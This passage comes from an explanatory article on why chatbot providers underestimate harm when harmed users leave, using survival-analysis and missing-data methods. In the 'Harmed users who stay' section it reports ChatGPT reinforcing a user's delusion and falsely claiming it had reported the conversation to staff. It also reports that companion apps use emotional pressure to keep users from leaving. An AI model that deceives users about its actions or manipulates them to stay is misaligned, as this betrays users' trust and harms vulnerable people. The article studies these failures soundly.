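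This is fairly weak evidence that badly served people leave. The workers typed tweets that the researchers had assigned to them, so they may not have spoken the dialect, and saying you would keep using a system is much easier than continuing to use it. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated all the later rounds because running them with real users would have cost too much. Surprisingly, with the new method, people who typed African-American English were more satisfied than people who typed Standard American English, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The errors counted by the training method did not quite match what people cared about.

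*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows why that mismatch matters. The researchers used the same kind of equation to find which fairness rule would keep both groups in the data. If errors make people leave, a rule that gives the groups equal error rates keeps each group's share of users equal to its share of new arrivals. Three other common rules can shrink one of the groups: using the same cut-off score for both, approving the same share of each, or wrongly approving the same share of unqualified people in each. Under the conditions of their proof, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling.

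No rule works for every product, because people leave for different reasons. If loan applicants leave because they were turned down, even correctly, equal error rates would not keep the groups' shares stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest first finding out why people leave, then choosing the rule to match. Their study doesn't establish those reasons, because it relies on proofs, artificial data and an income dataset to which the researchers added assumed departures.

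Keeping groups in the data would also solve only part of the monitoring problem. Suppose a chatbot harms a tenth of the users in each of two groups, and everyone harmed leaves. Each group still makes up the same share of users, but the provider can no longer observe anyone who was harmed.

### A recent trial of a coaching chatbot

Few tests since 2025 have followed real users long enough to see them leave. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active. The version without empathy had the highest percentage of dropouts (50%), followed by the standard version (33%) and the empathetic version (17%).

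The three figures add up to 100%, so each is probably that version's share of all the dropouts, not its dropout rate. Just six people leaving, split three, two and one, would produce exactly these percentages. The pattern fits the idea that a worse experience drives people away, but it could easily be chance, and a lack of empathy is not the same as harm.

People rated the three versions much more similarly. The researchers suggest that participants may not have consciously noticed the differences. Alternatively, the least satisfied people may have left before giving later ratings, which would be an example of informative censoring.

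### Harmed users who stay

Allan Brooks kept using ChatGPT after it began to harm him. Over nearly a month in 2025, it encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion gave him a reason to continue, because he thought the work was urgent. Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

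According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts of Brooks's conversations. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, and it falsely replied that it had alerted OpenAI's staff. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI had evidence of the harm in its logs and a complaint from Brooks, but it did not act on the complaint as a report of harm, so censoring did not cause these failures.

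His case also shows that the timing of a check matters. A provider that sampled conversations during that month would very likely have come across his, because it was so long. A survey of active users would miss someone like him who had quit some months earlier. In his message to OpenAI, Brooks worried that others might not be as lucky as he was in stepping away. People can stay attached to a product until something abruptly ends their use. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died that April.

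Experiments on companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, show that a chatbot can delay a user's exit. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the character by going. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing, and none of its replies used emotional pressure.

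The researchers tested these replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, people who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while people whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained the effect of that reply, while some of the others made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

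Staying an extra minute or so is very different from months of dependence, and the same tactics may even make users quit sooner. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 after a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this tactic held people longest without making them want to quit, so it may attract little scrutiny. These ratings are stated intentions from people who had only read about the app.

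*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations overall. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a long conversation as proof that a user will come back.

Attachment can also cause harm when the product changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which some users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Some people wrote about their chatbot as though it had died. The study did not measure whether people left, and people who post on Reddit are more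 likely to be heavy users. If many attached users did leave after such an update, comparing observed harm rates before and after it would be unreliable.

### When staying makes harm look more common

When harmed users are more likely to stay than other users, the observed harm rate is too high, as with the companion chatbot described earlier. If 4% of the harmed users in the worked example had left, instead of 70%, the observed rate would have been 5.9% rather than 1.9%, above the true rate of 5%.

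A real product is likely to cause some harms that keep people and others that drive them away. Suppose that 250 of the same 10,000 users become dependent and 4% of them leave, while another 250 get bad advice, realise it, and 70% of them leave. A fifth of the unharmed users leave, as before. The provider records 240 cases of dependence and 75 of bad advice among 7,915 stayers:

| | Dependence | Bad advice | Both |
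|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **Harm rate** | **2.5%** | **2.5%** | **5%** |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 240 | 75 | 315 |
| **Observed harm rate** | **3.0%** | **0.9%** | **4.0%** |

The total of 4.0% is not far from the true figure because the two errors partly cancel. But dependence looks more than three times as common as bad advice, although the two are equally common. A provider that used these figures to decide what to fix would put too little effort into improving the advice.

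Counting conversations instead of people would bias the figures further, because a dependent user may have hundreds of conversations while someone who quits after one bad answer has very few.

### Which harms are likely to drive people away

People seem most likely to leave when they notice that something went wrong, blame the product, and can easily go elsewhere. Refused requests and misunderstood questions meet the first two conditions. The third may explain why the bank's customers gave up so readily. Li and colleagues suggest that these customers knew they could use the bank's website or visit a branch instead. They contrast them with users of a voice-controlled calendar in an earlier study, who seldom quit. By the same reasoning, people will probably stop using an AI agent that deletes their files, unless an employer requires them to use it. Testing this prediction would first require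 deciding what counts as leaving an account or an agent.

Harms that feel good at the time, such as flattery, dependence and shared delusions, probably give users reasons to return rather than leave, at least until they recognise the problem or the product changes. The evidence is one well-documented case, experiments that lasted minutes, and forum posts, so it is weaker than the evidence that refusals end conversations.

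Many serious harms fit neither pattern. A person who follows medical advice without realising it is wrong has no reason to change how they use the chatbot. If they later become too ill to type, their record ends whether or not they blamed the advice. Even the direction of the error is uncertain for harms like these.

None of these studies recorded both a serious harm and whether the same person was still using the product months later. A provider would need both facts to calculate the retention ratio. It would also need to calculate the ratio separately for each kind of harm, because harms that drive people away and harms that keep them using the product could cancel out in an average.

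## Can the records of those who stayed reveal or repair the gap?

Tracing former users is slow and expensive, so a provider would like to estimate the missing harm from the records it already has. This requires certain assumptions about why people leave, and the records can't show whether those assumptions are true.

### Two worlds with the same records

In the worked example, before the update, the provider knows that 10,000 people joined, 2,250 left, and 150 of the 7,750 who stayed were harmed. At least two very different situations could have produced those records.

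In a low-harm world, harmed and unharmed users leave equally often, so the leavers have the same 1.9% harm rate as the stayers. In a high-harm world, 70% of harmed users and 20% of unharmed users leave, and the harm rate among leavers is 15.6%.

| | Low-harm world | High-harm world |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stayers | 7,750 | 7,750 |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 150 | 150 |
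| Harmed leavers, unrecorded | 44 | 350 |
| Harm rate among leavers | 1.9% | 15.6% |
| **Harm rate** | **1.9%** | **5%** |

The two worlds can also match in every other recorded detail, including when each user joined, what they typed and the day they left. A statistical test uses only the records, so it gives the same result in the high-harm world as in the low-harm one.

Having more users doesn't close the gap either. With 7,750 stayers, the 95% interval around the observed harm rate is about 1.6% to 2.2%. If a million people had joined and 775,000 had stayed, the interval would shrink to between 1.91% and 1.97%. But it reflects only chance variation among stayers. In the high-harm world the true rate would still be 5%, and the narrower interval would make the provider more confident in the wrong figure.

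The records are compatible with any number of harmed leavers, from none to all 2,250, and the bounds in the next section start from this range.

### Tsiatis's theorem

Statisticians met the same problem when they studied causes of death. An animal that dies of one disease can't later die of another, so nobody learns when the second disease would have killed it. Likewise, if a user leaves before harm is recorded, the provider doesn't learn when it would have been recorded.

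Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that if records show only whether harm or leaving came first, and when, they can't reveal how the times of the two events are related. A model in which harm and leaving are independent will always fit such records perfectly. So will infinitely many other models, which can imply different rates of harm.

To state this formally, let T be the day on which a user's harm would enter the records if the user never left, and let C be the day on which the user would leave if no harm were recorded first. The provider observes only the earlier of the two days and which event it was. Let

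H(t, c) = P(T > t and C > c)

be the chance that harm comes after day t and leaving after day c. The provider wants H(t, 0), the share of all users who are still unharmed on day t. Its records give two other quantities:

Q_T(t) = P(T > t and T < C)

Q_C(t) = P(C > t and C < T)

These are the share of users whose harm enters the records after day t and the share who leave after day t with no recorded harm. Tsiatis's first theorem equates the slope of Q_T at day t with the slope of H in its first argument where both arguments equal t. The records therefore describe H only along the line t = c, among people who have so far neither suffered a recorded harm nor left. The provider wants H(t, 0), which lies off that line.

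The second theorem constructs the independent model. Define

S_T(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ Q_T′(x) ÷ [Q_T(x) + Q_C(x)] dx )

and define S_C in the same way from Q_C. If T and C are independent and follow S_T and S_C, they reproduce the provider's records exactly. Tsiatis warned researchers against taking comfort from this. Some had assumed independence, found that their model fitted the data well, and treated the fit as support for the assumption, although an independent model can always fit.

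One of Tsiatis's examples shows how far off the answer can be. Suppose

H(t, c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

The last term links the two times, so people who would stay longest tend to be harmed soonest, as with dependent users of a companion chatbot. The true share of people still unharmed at time 10 is exp(−1), or 37%. A researcher who assumed the two times were independent would calculate exp(−2), or 14%, even with flawless data and a model that fit it perfectly.

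The usual calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, combines the daily harm rates among people still in the records into a survival curve. Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, compared eight assumptions used to justify it. The weakest one that works is that, at every moment, people still in the records are harmed at the same rate as everyone not yet harmed. That group includes people who have left, so the provider can't check even this assumption from its own data.

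A similar result holds for missing data in general. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) starts with any model in which leaving depends on the missing outcomes. It keeps the model's predictions about the recorded data and replaces those about the missing outcomes with the ones that would hold if the data were missing at random. The new model fits the records exactly as well as the old one. In the worked example, this procedure turns the high-harm world into the low-harm world.

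Researchers can get around these theorems by making stronger assumptions. *Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) shows that they can estimate the link between the two times if they assume that the times follow curves from suitable mathematical families. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded traits make this possible for particular kinds of model. The estimated harm rate among leavers then depends partly on the assumed shape, which researchers can check only against stayers. Molenberghs and colleagues make the same objection to published tests of whether data are missing at random, because each test assumes that a particular alternative model is correct.

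### Weighting the people who stayed

The provider can repair the gap if the data are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, leaving is unrelated to harm. The earlier correction for free users and subscribers was a simple case. The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which gives each person who stayed more weight the less likely similar people were to stay. *On weighting approaches for missing data* (2013) describes the result as a pseudo-population made of weighted copies of the people with complete records.

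Let X stand for a person's recorded traits. Let Y be 1 if the person suffers harm and 0 otherwise, let R be 1 if the person stays and 0 otherwise, and let π(X) be the share of people with traits X who stay. The provider can estimate π(X), because it knows who joined and who left. It can't see Y for leavers, but it can calculate R × Y ÷ π(X) for everyone, since this is zero for a leaver whatever the value of Y. Among people with traits X, the average of that quantity is

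E[R × Y ÷ π(X) | X] = E[R | X] × E[Y | X] ÷ π(X) = E[Y | X]

The first step splits the average of R × Y into two separate averages, which is valid only if staying is unrelated to harm among people with the same traits. The second step cancels the average of R with π(X) because they are equal. Averaging over traits then gives E[Y], the harm rate among everyone who joined.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 new users, and the provider records at sign-up that 2,000 of them are vulnerable in some way. Of these 2,000, 17% suffer harm and 50% leave. Of the other 8,000, 2% suffer harm and 10% leave. Within each group, harmed and unharmed users leave at the same rate.

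| | Vulnerable users | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmed | 340 | 160 | 500 |
| Stayers | 1,000 | 7,200 | 8,200 |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 170 | 144 | 314 |
| **Observed harm rate** | **17%** | **2%** | **3.8%** |
| Weight per stayer | 2 | 1 ÷ 0.9 | |
| Weighted harms | 340 | 160 | 500 |
| Weighted stayers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| **Weighted harm rate** | **17%** | **2%** | **5%** |

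The observed rate of 3.8% is too low because vulnerable users made up a fifth of the people who joined but only an eighth of those who stayed. The weights restore the original mix and so recover the true rate of 5%.

The provider could instead fill in the missing outcomes, which statisticians call imputation. It would assume a harm rate of 17% for the 1,000 vulnerable leavers and 2% for the 800 other leavers. That adds 186 harms to the 314 on record and gives the same total of 500. With many traits, the two methods can disagree. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data*, note that imputation is usually more precise but can involve extrapolating to people unlike any of the stayers, with large errors that are hard to notice. Double robust methods combine the two approaches and still give the right answer if either the model of who stays or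 the model of harm is wrong, but not both. They still require the leavers' outcomes to be missing at random.

The weights can also account for changes in people's circumstances after they join. In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) reanalysed a trial in which many patients had stopped their treatment or switched to the other one. They ended each patient's record at the first such change, then weighted the remaining patients using health measurements updated during the trial. They found evidence that the drug bactrim improved survival. A chatbot company could similarly use complaints to update its weights. If 90% of users stay through the first month, and half of those who complained stay through the second, a user who complained and stayed through both would get a weight of 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

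### What weighting needs

Weighting works only if no unrecorded cause affects both harm and leaving. If the provider in the example hadn't recorded who was vulnerable, it would have given all 8,200 stayers the same weight, and the estimate would have stayed at 3.8%. The provider also couldn't have detected the error from its records. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) notes that any observed data would be consistent with the assumption that censoring (here, leaving) is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded traits.

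Recording more traits can make the assumption more believable, but it intrudes on users' privacy. A chatbot company would need to know about traits such as mental illness, loneliness and money troubles, both for people who left and for people who stayed. Sign-up data are useful for this because they cover everyone who joined.

The other condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that some people of every type must stay. If every vulnerable user left, the provider would have no vulnerable stayers to weight. Even if a few stayed, the estimate would be unstable. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 vulnerable users stay, so each represents 100 people. About three of the 20 would have suffered harm, but if the number happened to be two, the estimate for the whole product would be 3.6%, and if it were five, 6.6%. Analysts often cap very large weights to reduce these swings, but capping underweights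 the vulnerable users and brings back some of the original error.

Failures of this condition leave visible signs in the data, unlike failures of the condition about unrecorded causes. A provider can look for groups in which few people stayed and for stayers with very large weights.

### When harm itself drives people out

Weighting doesn't correct the estimate in the original worked example, because harm itself makes those users leave. If the provider has no useful data on users' traits, every stayer gets the same weight, and the estimate is still 1.9%.

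The correct weights would depend on whether a user was harmed. Only 30% of harmed users stayed, so each harmed stayer should count as 3.33 people, while each unharmed stayer should count as 1.25. With those weights, the 150 harmed stayers would represent all 500 harmed users, and the estimate would be 5%. But the provider couldn't calculate the 30% without knowing how many harmed users had left.

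A recorded warning sign helps less than one might expect. Suppose that before anyone leaves, a classifier finds signs of distress in the conversations of 60% of the users who suffer harm and 5% of the others. That's a fairly good signal. The provider could then weight users with and without signs of distress separately:

| | Signs of distress | No signs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |
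| Stayers | 470 | 7,280 | 7,750 |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Weight per stayer | 1.65 | 1.27 | |
| Weighted harms | 148 | 76 | 224 |

The correction raises the estimate from 1.9% to only 2.2%, well below the true rate of 5%, because harmed users still leave more often than unharmed ones within each group. It would work fully only if the recorded signs accounted for the whole link between harm and leaving.

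Researchers can build that link into the weights by assumption. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* uses a model in which the chance of dropping out depends on the outcome itself, and the researcher sets the strength of that dependence in advance. In the worked example, harm multiplies the odds of leaving by 9.3. A provider that chose 9.3 would get the right answer of 5%, and one that chose 1 would get 1.9%, but both choices fit the records equally well.

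### Lenders that never see the people they reject

Some AI systems create gaps in their own data because their decisions determine which outcomes anyone will see. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that kept rejecting one group and so never learned who in it would have repaid. They also tested whether the problem would correct itself as the lender collected more data.

The researchers simulated eight settings for 12 rounds each. At the start, they removed every successful borrower in one group from the training data. In each round, the lender received 100 new applications plus repeat applications from people it had rejected, approved applicants its model rated more likely than not to repay, and retrained the model on the results.

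Retraining did not solve the problem. The affected group's approval rate never rose above 2.7% in any of the eight settings, compared with 33% to 66% when the lender started with representative data. The lender's own figures did not show this. In one setting, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, was 0.799 among applicants it had approved but 0.679 in the whole population. With representative training data, the two figures were 0.782 and 0.776.

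Approving a random 1% of the people whom the model would have rejected did help. In the same setting, this raised the group's approval rate from 0.3% to 14.9% and the true AUC to 0.739. Random approvals give every rejected applicant a known chance of entering the data, so by design they satisfy both conditions for weighting. But they can be slow. If a group makes up 1% of rejections and the lender rejects 100 people per round, approving 1% of them at random would produce about one example from that group every 100 rounds. Random approvals can also hurt people, since someone who gets a loan by chance and can't repay it may end up with a damaged credit record.

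These populations are artificial, and the researchers created the gap deliberately, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real lenders. Random approval also works only because the lender controls who enters the data, whereas a chatbot company can't make a random 1% of its former users come back.

### Warnings that prevent the event they predict

Hospitals use software that warns clinicians when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If the clinician responds and the treatment works, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The records don't include what would have happened without treatment, which is needed to tell whether the warning was right. Researchers call a prediction's effect on the outcome it predicts *performativity*.

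Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how badly the records can be distorted when clinicians act on a model's warnings. They simulated this for a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. The model's true AUC was 0.86. As clinicians treated more of the patients it flagged and treatment prevented more of the bad outcomes, the apparent AUC fell to 0.24, which is worse than guessing. The model hadn't changed, but treatment had prevented bad outcomes in the patients with the highest scores. A hospital that relied on the apparent AUC might abandon a tool that was preventing harm.

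One way to avoid this is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment hasn't changed their outcomes. But most of them have low predicted risk, so a measure such as their overall error rate would not apply to patients in general. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If the tool gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk and clinicians treat 800 of them, about 60 of the remaining 200 should have the event.

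They proved that this comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, and it fails if clinicians notice signs of illness that the tool doesn't use. The second condition is that any error this causes stays constant. Suppose clinicians always treat the sickest patients, so that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event only 20% of the time. If that figure later rises to 28% and the error hasn't changed, the true risk has also risen by 8 points. The hospital can detect this change without knowing the true level, much as a chatbot provider can follow a trend if the share of harmed users who leave stays constant.

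Feng and colleagues built a running alarm on this idea and tested it in simulations against one that used inverse-probability weighting. They gave the weighted alarm the true probabilities of treatment, which a real hospital wouldn't know. Even so, when clinicians had high trust in the tool, the weighted alarm had no power to detect that the tool had got worse, because clinicians treated nearly everyone at high risk and left almost no untreated patients to represent that group. The new alarm also took longer to detect the problem as trust increased.

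Feng and colleagues then applied the new alarm to a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. They suggest the cause could be changes in anti-nausea treatment, in the mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, or in patients' health after infection. These are plausible reasons for the model to get worse, but nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. The researchers also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The result therefore demonstrates the method but isn't strong evidence that it works.

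The choice of what to monitor also matters. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that clinicians can schedule early follow-up appointments. They compared six monitoring methods with a naive one that ignored the effect of the follow-ups. The naive method was the fastest to detect a problem that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other situations. Of the methods that adjusted for the follow-ups, the most powerful checked whether the tool's predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It needed no inverse weights, so it avoided the problem that a more accurate tool is more likely to leave some kinds of patient with no untreated cases.

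Assigning follow-ups partly at random, rather than leaving them to clinicians, increased the number of patients who received one. This sped up detection when the tool had become worse for those patients, but slowed it when the tool had become worse for patients without a follow-up, because there were fewer of them.

Even after an alarm, the hospital doesn't know how accurate its tool is. Ansari and colleagues try to estimate this by working out how many events the warnings prevented and adding them back to the number observed. Suppose a tool issues warnings for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 400 of the 1,000 would deteriorate without treatment. The warnings lead clinicians to treat 500 of them, chosen regardless of risk, and the treatment always works. The hospital then sees 200 of the 1,000 deteriorate, so the warnings appear to be right 20% of the time. If the hospital knows from other evidence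 that treatment lowers these patients' risk by 40 percentage points, it can calculate that the 500 treatments prevented 200 events. Adding them back gives 400 out of 1,000, or the correct 40%.

The general formula for the share of warnings that are right is

P(D | A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A)

where P(D | A) is the share of warned patients who deteriorate, P(A) is the share of all patients who get a warning, and CE(M) is the tool's effect on the overall rate of deterioration, which is negative if the tool helps. The researchers estimate CE(M) by multiplying the effect of treatment on the patients who receive it by the share of patients treated, and subtracting the same product from before the tool's introduction. Similar formulas correct the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool catches and the share of other patients whom it leaves alone.

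In simulations with a million patients and 100 clinicians, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. Without the correction, when the tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the share of warnings that were right appeared about 65% lower than it was.

The simulations tested the method under favourable conditions, however, because the simulated clinicians never based treatment on information hidden from the tool. Real clinicians may treat patients based on how ill they look, which could bias the estimated effect of treatment, and no test on the records would reveal the bias. For the example above, the researchers show that if the hospital overestimated the benefit of treatment by 10 percentage points, it would conclude that 45% of the warnings were right instead of 40%. The error would be close to zero if the tool changed which patients got treatment but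 not how many, as might happen in an intensive care unit that is always full.

The method also applies only to tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence clinicians only through warnings. Most importantly for other kinds of AI, the hospital must know who received treatment and have some independent evidence of its effect. When someone stops using a chatbot, the company usually doesn't know why they left or how leaving is related to harm, so it has no comparable number to put into the formula.

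## How wrong could the figure be?

A provider's records can't show how many of the users who left were harmed. The provider can still calculate the harm rate under several assumptions about that number and see how much the rate changes. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It doesn't recover the true rate, but it shows whether a safety conclusion depends on an unchecked assumption.

### One equation with one unknown

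The overall harm rate is a weighted average of two groups:

harm rate = share who stay × stayers' harm rate + share who leave × leavers' harm rate

The provider knows everything here except the leavers' harm rate. In the worked example, before the update, the 150 recorded harms make up 1.5% of the 10,000 people who joined, and 22.5% of those people left. So

harm rate = 1.5% + 0.225 × leavers' harm rate

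The harm rate is 1.5% if no leaver was harmed and 24% if every leaver was. These are the *worst-case bounds*, or Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and they require no assumption about why people left. The true rate of 5% lies between them.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of users who left, here 22.5 percentage points. Recruiting more users wouldn't narrow it unless a smaller share left. If only 2% had left, the bounds would be two points apart.

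Worst-case bounds can more easily show that a product has broken a safety limit than that it has kept to one. Suppose the limit is 3%, or 300 people in 10,000. If the provider has already recorded 310 harms, the product has broken the limit, whatever happened to the leavers. The bounds can show that the product has kept to the limit only if the recorded harms and all the leavers together number fewer than 300, which is impossible here because the product has 2,250 leavers.

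The bounds are also of little use for detecting trends. After the update, they run from 1% to 28%, so the true figure could have fallen by as much as 23 percentage points or risen by as much as 26.5.

### Assuming how much worse off the leavers are

Few people would believe that all 2,250 leavers came to harm. To get a narrower range, the provider has to assume something about how leavers compare with stayers. It can express the assumption as a *sensitivity parameter*, a number that the records can't supply. A simple choice is the ratio of the leavers' harm rate to the stayers':

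harm rate = stayers' harm rate × (share who stay + share who leave × ratio)

| Assumed ratio | Harm rate before the update | Harm rate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

A ratio of 1 means that leavers fare no worse than stayers, so the estimated harm rate equals the observed rate. The true ratio before the update was about 8.

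The provider can also work backwards from its safety limit. The harm rate would reach 3% if another 150 people were harmed among the 2,250 leavers, which is 6.7% of them, or about 3.4 times the stayers' rate. This ratio is the *tipping point*, the value at which the safety conclusion reverses. The provider could then report that the harm rate is below 3% unless leavers were harmed at least about 3.4 times as often as stayers.

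In the last column of the table, the harm rate appears to fall after the update at every ratio, although it doubled. The update drove out a larger share of the harmed users, which raised the true ratio from 8 to 24, and a provider that used the same ratio for both periods would miss this. The tipping point would also mislead the provider, because it rises from 3.4 to 5.4 and makes the product look more safely under the limit. To compare two periods, a provider has to let the ratio differ between them.

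### Shifting the missing outcomes

A provider that has recorded users' traits can compare leavers with similar stayers instead of applying a single ratio to all leavers. It first fills in the leavers' outcomes as though they were missing at random, then makes them worse by a chosen amount. In the earlier example with vulnerable users, filling in the outcomes added 186 harms among the leavers and brought the overall harm rate to 5%. If the provider suspects that leavers were harmed at twice the rate of similar stayers, it adds 372 harms instead, and the overall rate rises to 6.9%.

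Multiplying a harm rate by a large ratio can give a result above 100%. The vulnerable users had a harm rate of 17%, and eight times that is 136%. Analysts can avoid this by multiplying the odds instead. Multiplying the odds by eight raises the 17% rate to 62%.

These calculations are simple *pattern-mixture models*. Such a model groups people by which of their data are missing, describes each group's outcomes separately, and uses an assumption to link the groups. The provider can instead assume how strongly harm affects leaving, as in the previous section, where harm multiplied the odds of leaving by 9.3. For a yes-or-no harm, the two approaches are equivalent, because the leavers' odds of harm are also 9.3 times the stayers'. The provider can use whichever assumption it finds easier to judge.

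Oodally and colleagues report that drug regulators increasingly ask for tipping points when they suspect informative censoring. The researchers recommend first comparing the recorded traits of patients who left each arm with those of patients who stayed. They also caution against interpreting a tipping point on its own, because its size depends on what the method assumes about patients after they leave.

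### Correcting death rates in HIV programmes

HIV researchers have used both methods on real programmes. Brinkhof, Spycher and colleagues studied 15,915 patients who started treatment in five African programmes (*Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, 2010). Their sensitivity parameter was a hazard ratio, here a lost patient's risk of death at any given moment divided by the risk for a similar patient still in care.

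The researchers first fitted a statistical model of survival to the recorded data, using traits such as age, sex and stage of disease. For each lost patient, the model then generated a random time of death, with the risk multiplied by the chosen hazard ratio. The researchers counted a patient as a survivor if the generated death fell after the first year. They repeated this ten times and combined the results.

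The researchers chose the hazard ratios using earlier studies that had traced lost patients. In those studies, mortality among the lost fell from about 60% in programmes that lost 5% of their patients to about 20% in programmes that lost half. The researchers used this pattern to predict mortality among each programme's lost patients from the share it had lost, then found the hazard ratio that matched the prediction.

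| Programme | Patients lost | Hazard ratio | One-year mortality if lost patients fare the same | Adjusted mortality | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khayelitsha, South Africa | 5.7% | 20 | 9.3% | 11.8% | 27% |
| Gugulethu, South Africa | 8.3% | 23 | 9.1% | 12.2% | 34% |
| CePReF, Côte d'Ivoire | 12.6% | 18 | 8.6% | 13.8% | 60% |
| AMPATH, Kenya | 22.0% | 12 | 5.9% | 10.2% | 73% |
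| Lighthouse, Malawi | 28.9% | 6 | 10.8% | 16.9% | 56% |

Gugulethu had the highest hazard ratio but one of the smallest increases, because it had lost few patients. The researchers also tried ratios from 1 to 40 for patients with typical characteristics. Estimated mortality rose from 5.8% at a ratio of 1 to 7.9% at 10 and 11.0% at 40. The rise slowed because each patient can die only once, so a very high ratio mostly brings forward deaths already included in the estimate. For the same reason, a hazard ratio can't replace the simple ratio in the worked example. In the Kenyan programme, a hazard ratio of 12 corresponded to 42% mortality among lost patients, about seven times the programme's unadjusted figure.

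A separate study that traced lost patients in the Kenyan programme put mortality at 10.7%, close to the adjusted 10.2%. Brinkhof and colleagues considered this a validation of their method. But the tracing study's correction raised mortality sixfold, while theirs did not quite double the crude figure of 5.7%, so the two studies still differ on how much the records had missed.

Egger, Spycher and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, made the correction simple enough for clinic staff to do with a ruler. They designed a nomogram, a printed chart on which a straight line across the scales gives the answer to a formula. The formula is the bracket from the worked example:

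correction factor = share not lost + share lost × (mortality among the lost ÷ mortality among those in care)

At two clinics in the Kenyan programme, about 40% of patients were lost. Mortality was 20.0% among the lost patients whom tracers found and 2.2% among those in care, a ratio of 9.1. The correction factor is 4.3, which gives an overall mortality of 9.5%. Tracers learned the fate of only 621 of the 3,624 lost patients, and the others may have fared worse. Overall mortality would be 11.4% if 25% of the lost patients had died, and 13.5% if 30% had.

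Egger and colleagues then corrected one-year mortality in 11 programmes with 24,257 patients. They had no tracing results for these programmes, so they again used earlier studies to predict mortality among patients lost to follow-up. The corrections raised mortality by between 1.6 and 9.9 percentage points. The programme with the lowest uncorrected mortality, 1.3%, had lost 28.7% of its patients. Its corrected mortality was 11.6%, higher than that of four other programmes.

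They concluded that when a programme loses fewer than 10% of its patients, mortality among those in care is usually a reasonable estimate of overall mortality, too low by only a few points. An error of that size may be acceptable when mortality is around 10%, but it matters more for rare harms. In one programme that had lost 6.6% of its patients, correcting the estimate raised it from 3.8% to 7.6%. A chatbot provider with a 3% limit could not ignore an error that large.

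### Comparing two groups with missing outcomes

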